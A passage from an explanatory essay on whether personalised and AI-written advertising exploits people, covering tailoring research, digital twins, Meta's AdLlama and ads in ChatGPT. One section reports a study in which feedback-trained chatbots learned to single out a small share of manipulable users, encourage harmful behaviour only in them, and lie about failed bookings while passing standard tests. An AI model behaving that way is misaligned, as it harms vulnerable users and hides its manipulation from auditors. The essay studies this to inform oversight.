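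Tailoring a message to the person usually makes it only slightly more persuasive. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments, with more than 200,000 participants in total, on messages that match people's goals, needs or values. Matching increased persuasion by an average of r = 0.20, which means that someone who reads a matching message will be more persuaded than someone who reads the comparison message about 61% of the time. Other kinds of tailoring, such as by age or by beliefs about risk, usually have an average effect below r = 0.10.

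Many of these experimenters knew what their participants cared about because they had asked them or had prompted the motive themselves. If an advertiser had to rely on guesses that correlated at 0.22 with the truth, and a mismatch reduced persuasion as much as a match increased it, the 61% would fall to just under 52%. This rough estimate is close to the near-zero effect that Perla and colleagues report, although they used a different method.

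The calculation doesn't apply to all personalised advertising. A shop that knows a woman searched for mattresses doesn't need to guess her personality, and an ad delivery system can learn, without measuring any trait, which captions people like her respond to. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues also found larger effects when messages matched people's circumstances than when they matched lasting differences between individuals. Weak personality predictions are therefore good evidence against psychological targeting, but little evidence about systems that respond to recent behaviour.

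### Ads written by language models

Language models can cheaply write a different caption for each personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) tested such captions. In one experiment, people rated AI-written iPhone ads aimed at different personalities and said how much they would pay for the phone. The ad for extraverts raised the price people named by about $33 for each additional standard deviation of extraversion. The ad for people high in openness raised it by about $19 for each additional standard deviation of openness, but that result could more easily be due to chance.

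The researchers related these prices to participants' personality scores. If an advertiser had to infer extraversion, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with the real trait, a difference of one standard deviation in the prediction would correspond to only 0.22 of a standard deviation in the trait, and the $33 would shrink to about $7. Participants also only said what they would pay for a phone, without buying one.

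In the first study in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people judged one-line ads for an imaginary phone. Each ad was written by either GPT-3.5 or a person, and aimed at readers high in openness or in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel stress). Participants chose the AI's lines and the human lines about equally often (51.1% and 48.9% of the time).

This study also tested whether ads worked better on people whose personality they were written for. With the AI's ad for openness, people high in that trait rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for others. The human ad showed a similar difference. The ads for neuroticism did no better with neurotic people, whose intention to buy was slightly lower than other people's, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is only one small study, but it suggests that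 appealing to people's anxieties doesn't reliably persuade anxious people.

The second study, with 800 participants, replaced tailoring with general principles of persuasion, such as expert authority or popularity with other buyers. Participants preferred the AI's ads by 59.1% to 40.9%. The AI's ads did best when they appealed to authority, at 63.0%, and tied when they appealed to scarcity, because participants tended to distrust claims that time was running out.

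The two studies used different tools, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that AI is better at general persuasion than at tailoring. The first used GPT-3.5 only for text, while the second chose among text from GPT-5 and two other recent models and added AI-generated pictures. Many participants praised the look of the AI's ads. Ads from newer models might well have won the first study too. The second study shows that an advertiser can gain a good deal from AI without knowing anything about the customer, at least as measured by which ad people say they prefer.

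### Debates and political opinions

Much of the research on language models and persuasion concerns political opinions. In one widely cited experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information.

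The two figures describe an effect of the same size. Raising even odds (1 to 1) by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 64.4%. GPT-4 differed from the human debater both in being an AI and in having the information, so the comparison shows that the combination was effective but not how much of the advantage came from tailoring.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study that separated these influences. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation: giving the model the person's opinion and the reasons for it, training models on conversations that came with personal details,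 and using a second model with access to those details to pick the most promising reply.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Other changes did more:

- Telling the model to give facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, which raised the total effect from about 8.3 to 10.6 points.
- Using a second model to choose the most persuasive replies added 2.32 points for open-source models, though much less for the leading commercial ones.
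- Having a conversation added 2.94 points compared with reading a 200-word message by the same model, GPT-4o, and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5.

The last of these results makes the first harder to interpret. In a conversation, a person states her objections and the model answers them, so even the "unpersonalised" conversations adapted to the individual. The 0.43 points measure the added effect of giving the model information about a person beyond what she reveals in the conversation. An ad in a feed can't adapt to her replies, so prior data might add more to its persuasiveness.

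The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model that persuades people with many factual claims, some of them false, is giving them bad reasons, and it can give the same reasons to everyone. This fits the parity view better than the difference view, at least for political arguments.

More recent work also shows that AI can be persuasive without personal data. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans in seven studies published by May 2025. Only one of their twelve comparisons involved personalisation, and it came from the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that, on social and political issues, AI had out-persuaded strong human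 opponents, including elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions.

Personality matching seems to affect what people think of a political ad. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* matched ads to people's measured openness, and these ads kept their advantage over non-matching ads even when people had been warned. However, people can find an ad persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence on tailoring by language models as mixed. It cites experiments in which a chatbot asked for charitable donations. Changing the chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect whether they gave.

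The political results may not hold for shopping. Yeo and colleagues found an advantage for personalised ads in commerce but none in politics, perhaps because people are quicker to suspect manipulation in politics. People's views on immigration are also likely to be more settled than their views on which mattress to buy. Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much personal data adds to a political argument, but commercial ads could gain more from that data.

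### Trials with donations and real advertising

Few experiments on tailoring by language models have involved people's own money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two trials in which about 1,300 Americans read posts from six charities and decided how much of a ten-cent bonus to give away. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see an appeal written for young, secular, left-wing women.

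The AI's posts raised slightly more money than the human ones in both trials, and the difference was statistically significant. The results for tailoring were less consistent. In the first trial, posts that suited somebody else did worse, while in the second, posts that suited the reader did better. The researchers had asked participants about themselves, so they knew which posts fitted. An advertiser that has to guess will sometimes choose the wrong post and lose sales, which is why the calculation for the mattress maker subtracts those sales.

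Ten cents is a small stake, and charity is another area where Yeo and colleagues found no advantage for personalised ads. Companies have also tested AI-written advertising on real customers, but these tests mostly concern general improvements:

- In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), AI rewrote marketing messages using the results of earlier campaigns. The best AI version got 45.1% more engagement than the best human one.
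- *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes search ads that AI adapted to the words in the search. The ads appeared more often and got more clicks in total, but the proportion of viewers who clicked hardly changed.
- An online retailer in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) used AI for the titles of its Google ads. Clicks fell by 10.3%, with no significant change in sales.

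Only the last of these figures includes purchases, and none of the tests tailored the wording to an individual. The tests do show that AI can make an ad better or worse without personalising it, so the gains that advertisers report from automated systems are hard to interpret.

Suppose 0.8% of people who see the mattress maker's old caption buy a mattress. The company's AI tool writes fifty new captions, and the best of them would raise that figure to 1.1% if everybody saw it. The delivery system instead chooses a caption for each person, and 1.15% buy. Sales rise by 44%, and the company may credit personalisation, but showing everyone the best caption would have produced six-sevenths of the increase. To measure the seventh that tailoring added, the platform would have to show the best caption to one random group and individually chosen captions to another.

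## Can a system find and use a person's weak points?

The small average effect of tailoring doesn't rule out exploitation, since a system could treat most people well and exploit a few. Sales records don't show whether this happens, because a sale looks the same whether the ad told a woman with a sore back that the mattress was firmer than her old one or frightened her at an hour when she couldn't think clearly.

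A firm could look for weak points by building a model of each person and predicting what would sway her. It could also try many messages on many people, without modelling anyone, and keep whatever works. If either method succeeds, firms can exploit people's weak points. Showing that they actually do so, and that their customers end up worse off, requires other evidence.

### Traits and passing states

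Software is poor at inferring lasting traits. Digital traces predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, according to the review by Perla and colleagues. But many weak points are passing states, like tiredness or panic about the rent, and these leave traces too, such as when someone is online, how often they check their bank balance and what they search for.

In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report on children and teenagers for an American advocacy group, Kopp (2026) argues that commercial AI increasingly infers such states in the moment, acts on them and then discards them, so the firm need not add anything to a stored profile. People also tell chatbots about their worries directly, which leaves less to infer. Kopp describes what these systems can do but doesn't establish how often their guesses are right.

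A system's guesses about individuals may often be wrong and still concentrate an ad on the people it is most likely to harm. Suppose that on a given evening 50 of 1,000 users are panicking about money. Software that looks for signs of panic picks out 35 of them, along with 190 of the 950 who are calm. It is wrong about 84% of the people it picks out. But a lender that shows its ad only to those 225 people still reaches 70% of the panicking users, while showing the ad to less than a quarter of all users. Someone who sees the ad is about three times as likely to be panicking as a user chosen at random (16% against 5%). The calm people mostly ignore the ad, which costs the lender little.

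Kopp goes further and says that automated tools such as Meta's Advantage+ assess people's susceptibility, whatever the platforms call it. This overstates what the tools predict. Their predictions, such as the estimated action rate in Meta's auction, don't explain why someone is likely to buy, so they don't measure susceptibility as such. For the same reason, a platform can't use these predictions to show that it leaves susceptible people alone.

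### Digital twins

The most ambitious model of a person is a digital twin, a language model given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would. Market researchers want to use twins to test messages on simulated customers before sending them to real ones.

Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, built twins of 301 young smokers to find out which messages would help each of them quit. The method has four steps:

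1. **Collect data.** Each smoker answered questions about age, income, smoking habits, motivation to quit and so on, and rated ten messages.
2. **Write the prompt.** The researchers gave a language model the smoker's profile and seven of the ten messages, with the smoker's ratings.
3. **Simulate the answer.** The model predicted how the smoker would rate a message whose rating it had not seen, on a scale of one to five.
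4. **Choose the message.** Whoever runs the campaign sends the messages with the highest predicted ratings.

The researchers checked the predictions against the three ratings they had held back. The best twins predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on whether the question was about the message's content, its help with cravings or its help with quitting. Merging the five possible ratings into three (negative, neutral and positive) raised the figures to between 66% and 75%. Most ratings were favourable, which makes guessing easier. The best twins' agreement with the real ratings was about a quarter of the way from the level expected by chance to perfect agreement.

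Language models without the smoker's past ratings were right at most 39% of the time, even when given the full profile. So the twins did better mainly because they had the smoker's responses to similar messages.

Han and colleagues wanted to help people stop smoking, but the same four steps would work for a company that wanted them to continue. The company would only have to ask the twin a different question. However, rating something is very different from buying it, and the smokers had agreed to answer the study's questions.

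Twins do much worse on unfamiliar questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. Their accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict who will answer higher than others, which is more useful to a manipulator.

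| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. A correlation of 0.20 puts about 56% of people on the correct side of the median, by the formula used earlier for personality.

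Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins resemble one another too closely, rely on demographic stereotypes, represent some groups better than others, have political biases, and are too rational. The last matters most for manipulation. The 500 questions included 48 from classic experiments on biases, so the model had direct evidence of each person's mistakes, much like what an irrationality profile would contain. The twins were still more rational than the people. A firm using them to find people's weak points would probably miss many.

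Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results from a German household survey not designed for building twins. They made twins of 500 people and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.59, which would put about 70% of people on the correct side of the median. They think firms could do the same with data from loyalty schemes, customer databases and repeat surveys.

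That may be optimistic, because the test questions came from the same survey as the training data, whereas Peng and colleagues used new studies. The German survey also has more than 900 answers per person from a single year, covering work, family and spending. A furniture shop is more likely to have a list of purchases and clicks. Better language models alone may not close the gap. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite research in which the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it behave less like people.

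The test closest to advertising comes from *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). An AI interviewer talked to 139 American homeowners about windows and doors, and another 154 answered fixed questions. The researchers used each person's answers to build a digital twin, a model meant to predict their responses, and tested it on a real company's mailers, commercials and marketing claims. The twins predicted people's responses better than demographic facts did. The AI's follow-up questions produced longer and deeper answers but didn't make the twins more accurate.

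Deng and colleagues also asked people and twins to explain their responses. People tended to react quickly and intuitively, while the twins reasoned step by step, especially about pictures and videos. Twins therefore seem least reliable for quick reactions, which a manipulator would most want to predict because manipulation often relies on them.

The predictions improved when the researchers gave each twin the person's response to one similar task. This fits the result with the smokers, whose past ratings were more useful than their profiles. A large platform already has records of how its users responded to many ads, and it can learn from those records without simulating anyone.

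### Learning what works without knowing why

Suppose the mattress maker gives the delivery system two captions. One appeals to comfort ("Wake up without the ache") and the other to fear ("Every bad night damages your heart"). The system shows them at random and counts the clicks on each.

| | Comfort caption | Fear caption |
|---|---|---|
| Day and evening | 200 of 10,000 (2.0%) | 150 of 10,000 (1.5%) |
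| Around 3 a.m. | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| All hours | 220 of 11,000 (2.0%) | 190 of 11,000 (1.7%) |

An advertiser limited to one caption for everybody would choose the comfort caption. A system that can account for the hour shows that caption by day and the fear caption to people browsing at 3 a.m. It might use the fear caption in nine out of ten night-time slots and keep testing the comfort caption in the tenth. It would then get about 38 clicks per 1,000 showings at that hour, compared with 30 when it split the slots evenly between the two captions.

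The system has data on the hour and on clicks, but none on insomnia. It would have done the same if everyone awake at 3 a.m. were a nurse on a night shift. The company may never find out that its ads are frightening people who can't sleep, because a report on the whole campaign would show only that clicks went up.

As with the loan ad, the fear caption may simply be more relevant to these people, who have more reason than others to care about how bad sleep affects their health. The company could check by comparing return rates. Suppose 8% of 3 a.m. buyers who saw the comfort caption return the mattress, compared with 20% of those who saw the fear caption. That would suggest that fear was leading people to make purchases they regretted. A system that optimises for clicks doesn't take returns into account, so someone at the company would have to decide to look at them.

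Meta has similarly trained a language model to write ads. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) started with past Facebook ads that advertisers had run with several texts but otherwise identical content. They paired the texts and trained a scoring model to rate the one with the higher click rate above the other. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a second model, AdLlama, to write texts that would score highly. The training penalised AdLlama for long texts and for drifting too far from its original style.

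In a ten-week experiment in early 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a version trained only to imitate selected ads. People clicked on about 3.3% of the ads shown by advertisers with AdLlama, compared with about 3.1% for the other group, a relative increase of 6.7%. Advertisers with AdLlama also made more variations of their ads. AdLlama was a small model even for 2024, so a newer one might do better.

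The experiment doesn't show that AdLlama exploits individuals. AdLlama learned from average clicks, with thousands of people in effect rating each text, so it learned what works on Facebook users in general. It also trained only once, on old data, and advertisers chose which of its texts to run. In these respects it resembles a copywriter who has studied many successful ads, which is consistent with the parity view.

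However, Meta's delivery system then chooses which of the texts each viewer sees, so the two systems together could exploit a weakness that neither represents. AdLlama's training objective also didn't measure whether a text was true or whether people were glad they had clicked. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to count purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal. The gain of roughly two clicks per 1,000 showings is an average, and the experiment doesn't show who made the extra clicks.

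### When a model learns whom to mislead

The strongest evidence that training can produce targeted manipulation comes from chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get a thumbs up from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about something they were tempted to do, such as taking drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest rewarded sensible advice.

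When every user was gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, even though it started from a safety-trained model. When the researchers made only 2% of users gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Nobody had instructed it to treat the two groups differently, but it could get the highest score only by doing so.

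This kind of behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are gameable, an auditor who read the conversations of fifty randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user (0.98^50). With that share of gameable users, the trained models scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This makes it difficult to use stated intentions to judge whether a system manipulates people.

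Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In a flight-booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

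No real people took part in these experiments. The researchers wrote the hints that revealed the gameable users, and real customers may be harder to identify. A chatbot can also say anything, while an ad delivery system can only choose from the ads it has. The experiments show what can happen when a minority of users rewards harmful treatment and the system can recognise them. Advertising could meet both conditions, as the man who borrows when he panics illustrates, but finding out how often it does would require evidence from real firms and customers.

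### Whether firms have exploited weak points

The best-known case is the leaked Facebook document of 2017 that Susser and colleagues discuss. Two Australian Facebook executives wrote it, reportedly for a pitch to a major bank. According to SFist (2017), it listed emotional states that Facebook could identify from how teenagers used the service, such as "insecure", "overwhelmed" and "worthless". Some were as young as 14. The document also mentioned "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

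Facebook told reporters that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state", according to RNZ's *Is Facebook selling information about your mood to advertisers?* (2017). IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals* reports that the company also said the data were anonymous and aggregated and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. But Facebook admitted that the research had bypassed its review process, and Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens* reports that the company had shared the research with an advertiser.

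The document is good evidence that Facebook staff believed they could detect these moods and thought an advertiser would be interested, but it isn't evidence that the detection was accurate or that any teenager saw an ad because of it. If the data really were aggregated, an advertiser might have learned only that teenagers feel worse at certain times of the week. Scheduling a campaign around that would be closer to buying television time than to targeting a person.

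In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company could tell when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and shared that information with advertisers. She gave the example of a girl who deletes a selfie and might then see an ad for a beauty product. Meta rejected her testimony as false. An insider's account is stronger evidence than a sales document that ads were targeted this way, but it doesn't establish how many there were or what effect they had.

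Facebook's denial also covers only the tools it offers advertisers. Even if a company offers no tool for targeting sad teenagers, its delivery system can learn that some ads do well with people who have just deleted a photograph. To rule that out, Meta would have to test which ads vulnerable teenagers receive.

A man who described himself as a recovering gambling addict sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its marketing between 2017 and about the end of 2018. He argued that the company had collected his data through cookies without his consent and used it to target him with marketing that fuelled his gambling (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025). The High Court in London ruled in his favour in January 2025 because the company had not obtained valid consent (Brick Court Chambers, *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim*, 2025).

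In 2026 the Court of Appeal held that the judge had used the wrong test for consent. The case will return to the High Court, according to SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026). The appeal concerned what a company has to prove about consent, so the ruling didn't settle whether the marketing took advantage of an addiction.

A betting company, like the lender before payday, can target vulnerable customers without setting out to find them. Suppose a casual customer loses £5 a month and a compulsive one loses £500. Software that ranks customers by expected revenue will put the compulsive gambler at the top and offer him the free bets. The company could easily find this pattern in its own records.

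The evidence on credit is less direct, and the loan ad before payday remains hypothetical. The closest evidence concerns financial fraud. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) describes a study of complaints to American regulators after Apple let iPhone users stop apps from tracking them across other apps and websites. Complaints about fraud fell substantially. Fraudsters may have been using targeted ads to find likely victims, but less tracking also means that fewer companies hold data that criminals can steal. The fall in complaints is consistent with either explanation.

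### Whether buyers end up worse off

Exploitation should show in what people buy. If targeted ads mostly serve customers' interests, the advertised products should be at least as good as what customers would otherwise find. Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022), in *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, tested this by comparing products from ads aimed at their participants with alternatives. According to Digital Content Next (2023), a trade body for publishers, 489 people took part in the first of two experiments in a later version of the work. The advertised products cost more and came from sellers the participants knew less well, and the participants thought their quality was lower.

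This counts against Holmen's defence of personalised ads, that good data lead to good offers, but it is weaker evidence of exploitation. Moradi and colleagues point out that a higher price may be worth paying to save the trouble of searching, and that ads help lesser-known sellers compete with famous ones. The comparison with search results also can't show that targeting is to blame, because a generic ad from the same seller might offer an equally bad deal.

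In another experiment they describe, researchers asked people to install or remove ad blockers. Those who installed one regretted fewer of their purchases, and those who removed one became less satisfied with what they had recently bought. Regret is close to what a theory of manipulation predicts, because someone who bought for a bad reason may realise it later. But an ad blocker removes generic ads as well as personalised ones, so the result also fits the parity view. Moradi and colleagues call the evidence on consumers "mixed and highly contextual". Alessandro Acquisti co-wrote the review and ran both experiments with colleagues, so other teams should repeat them.

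One audit did isolate the effect of targeting from that of advertising in general. Lam, Pandit and colleagues built a browser extension called Intervenr for *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023), and 244 Americans used it for two weeks. In the first week they saw their usual ads. The researchers then paired them at random and swapped their ads, so that in the second week each person saw only ads targeted at a stranger.

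Participants rated their interest in their own ads at 3.89 out of 7, just below neutral, and their interest in their partner's ads at 2.74. They also felt that their partner's ads represented them less well. So targeting made ads more relevant, but the average participant still didn't find them interesting.

After a week with the partner's ads, however, people's interest in those ads rose by 16.9%, while interest in their own fell by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent benefit of targeting comes from repetition, because people grow to like what they see often. Broadcast advertisers have relied on this effect for decades. The rise needs confirming, because an analysis that combined both sets of ads found no significant change in interest between the two weeks. Participants also still saw their own ads on their phones, so the swap was incomplete.

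The audit provides little support for the idea that advertising systems know people intimately, but it measured interest, and a person can be most susceptible to an ad she would never call interesting. Participants clicked on 123 of more than 300,000 ads, far too few to show whether the swap changed what anyone bought. The researchers also swapped all of a person's ads at once, which would hide a system that behaves differently only at 3 a.m. or in the week before payday. In a larger audit, researchers could leave each person's ads alone but change the hour at which they appear, then ask people which purchases they returned or regretted. If regret was most common among people who were short of sleep or money, that would be evidence that the timing had exploited them.

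## Advertising inside AI assistants and whether it differs in kind

An advertising system has to infer from searches and clicks that a woman sleeps badly, but she may tell an AI assistant directly. Companies can make money from such conversations in four ways, and each raises different objections. The table shows what each would mean for a woman who asks an assistant about mattresses.

| Form | What she sees | Status in December 2026 |
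|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad | A box marked as sponsored, next to the assistant's answer | On sale in ChatGPT, in 89 countries by October |
| Sponsored agent | A separate chat with the mattress maker's own AI agent, which opens after she clicks on an ad | On test in ChatGPT since September, with some American advertisers |
| Sponsored recommendation | An answer that favours the mattress because its maker has paid | Built by researchers; OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers |
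| Chat data used elsewhere | An ordinary ad in her Instagram feed, chosen because of what she told an assistant | In use at Meta |

### ChatGPT's first year of advertising

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", according to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, 2026).

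OpenAI started a test of ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. The company's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the terms. Every ad is labelled as sponsored and kept visually separate from the answer. Advertisers never see a user's chats, only totals such as the number of clicks. More expensive plans carry no ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, but Go subscribers can't, as the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC (2026) notes in *Advertising Will Change AI*.

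By mid-August the ads had reached eight more countries, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that they would launch in 31 European countries the following week. In October the total reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

ChatGPT's advertising system soon resembled those of older platforms. In May, OpenAI gave businesses a self-service tool that let them pay per click, though OpenAI still controlled which ad each user saw (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Advertisers could also track whether a click led to a purchase. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), by the end of August advertisers in most campaigns paid for clicks or aimed for an outcome such as a sale, and the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

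Advertisers can target ChatGPT users by email address, phone number or a phone's unique identifier, as well as by conversation, as Cox (2026) reported in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*. The mattress maker could therefore aim its ad at a woman who had once given it her email address, much as it could by uploading a customer list to Facebook.

In February OpenAI ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. That would keep ads away from a question about why someone's back hurts, but not from a question about which mattress to buy. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by 12 August OpenAI had changed its ad rules four times since March and allowed some ads for health and finance. Allowing ads for health products doesn't by itself allow them beside questions about symptoms, because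 a rule about what firms may advertise is different from a rule about which conversations may carry ads.

OpenAI has said that its principles of independent answers and private conversations will "always remain true", so CIPPIC goes too far when it complains that the principles describe OpenAI's present approach without committing it to anything. But OpenAI made no such promise about the excluded topics, and said from the start that it would expand as its safeguards matured.

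### Agents that work for the advertiser

On 16 September OpenAI announced Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled chat with a business's sponsored agent, explain what matters to her, ask questions and follow a link to the firm's website. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes this chat as distinct from ChatGPT's own answers and separate from the conversation in which the ad appeared. If that separation holds, the agent receives only the information she gives it.

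The option had already appeared in OpenAI's advertising tool in August. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026) explains how a business sets up its agent. OpenAI's software first scans the firm's website and builds a profile of the business, including the questions customers tend to ask. The firm then adds its own instructions, a product list, connections to live data and forms for collecting customers' details. The instructions could affect customers the most. A mattress maker could tell its agent to explain firmness and delivery or, unless OpenAI's rules prevented it, to repeatedly mention what bad sleep does to the heart.

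The advertising company Smartly already offers clients something similar on Meta's platforms, an ad that opens a chat with a shopping agent. Smartly says this format produces five times more sales than Meta's basic ads, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*. But Smartly sells the format, and people who choose to chat were probably already closer to buying.

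The labelled ads are also becoming more responsive. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), writing for the Korean news site inews24, describes a feature that adjusts an ad's text to the conversation. Meta's delivery system picks one of fifty captions to show the woman in her feed, while this feature could let a ChatGPT ad refer to what she had just said.

### Whether past chats affect the ads

Accounts of how ChatGPT chooses ads conflict. OpenAI's February announcement lists three factors: the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her past interactions with ads. But on 31 August, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the choice depends on the current topic and the user's rough location and device type, and that earlier chats play no part unless she opts in.

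Most of the conflict comes from differences in date and country. The February terms applied to the United States, where users could switch off the use of past chats and memory. On the day Pogorelec's article appeared, OpenAI wrote that its use of anything beyond the current conversation depends on the country and the user's settings. Pogorelec doesn't name a country, but the ads were due to reach Europe in the preceding days, so the opt-in rule most likely applies to the European version.

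An American on the Free plan might therefore see a mattress ad because of a chat last month about moving house. A German who hasn't opted in should see it only if it relates to her current conversation.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and then runs the ad auction. Someone who asks about mattresses, mentions a bad back and gives a $400 limit in a single conversation has given that model more information than most search queries would.

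### Who saw the first ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit of ads in ChatGPT, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, on 5 August 2026. They used "sock puppets", fake accounts that differ in known ways, to compare what each received. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the 91 accounts represented people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood demographics, and that the researchers collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers using 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations.

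That is about one ad for every 35 conversations. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools, found ads on 25% to 30% of 50,000 commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. SE Ranking's figure may be higher because it looked only at commercial queries.

Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income was associated with 2% lower odds of an ad (an odds ratio of 0.98). If the pattern holds across the range, an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000 would see roughly 2.7 times as many ads as one from a $100,000 neighbourhood (1/0.98^50). This treats the ratio of odds as the ratio of ads seen, which is nearly right because ads were rare. Because the published ratio is rounded,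 the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 3.5.

The audit can't show what caused this pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain audiences, the system may have assigned the accounts different values, or the accounts' conversations may have differed. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, though their sample was too small to rule one out. Among real users, income probably matters more than the audit suggests, because people who can afford a more expensive plan can avoid the ads.

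Retailers and information companies placed about 57% of the ads, which mostly promoted the advertiser rather than a particular product. The researchers also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. This confirms what OpenAI says about the layout, but an answer can look separate from an ad and still favour the advertiser. The audit also used fake accounts rather than real people, who might be tired or short of money, so it measures who gets ads but can't show whether the ads exploit anyone.

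### What other companies do

OpenAI came late to advertising in AI products. Schneier and his co-author write that the search company Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024 and that Microsoft added them to its assistant, Copilot, a few months later. They also list ads in Google's AI Mode and in Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) describes how three of these companies use conversations to target ads. Google chooses ads for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, using both the search and the generated answer. Microsoft uses signals from the conversation to make Copilot's ads more relevant. Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps.

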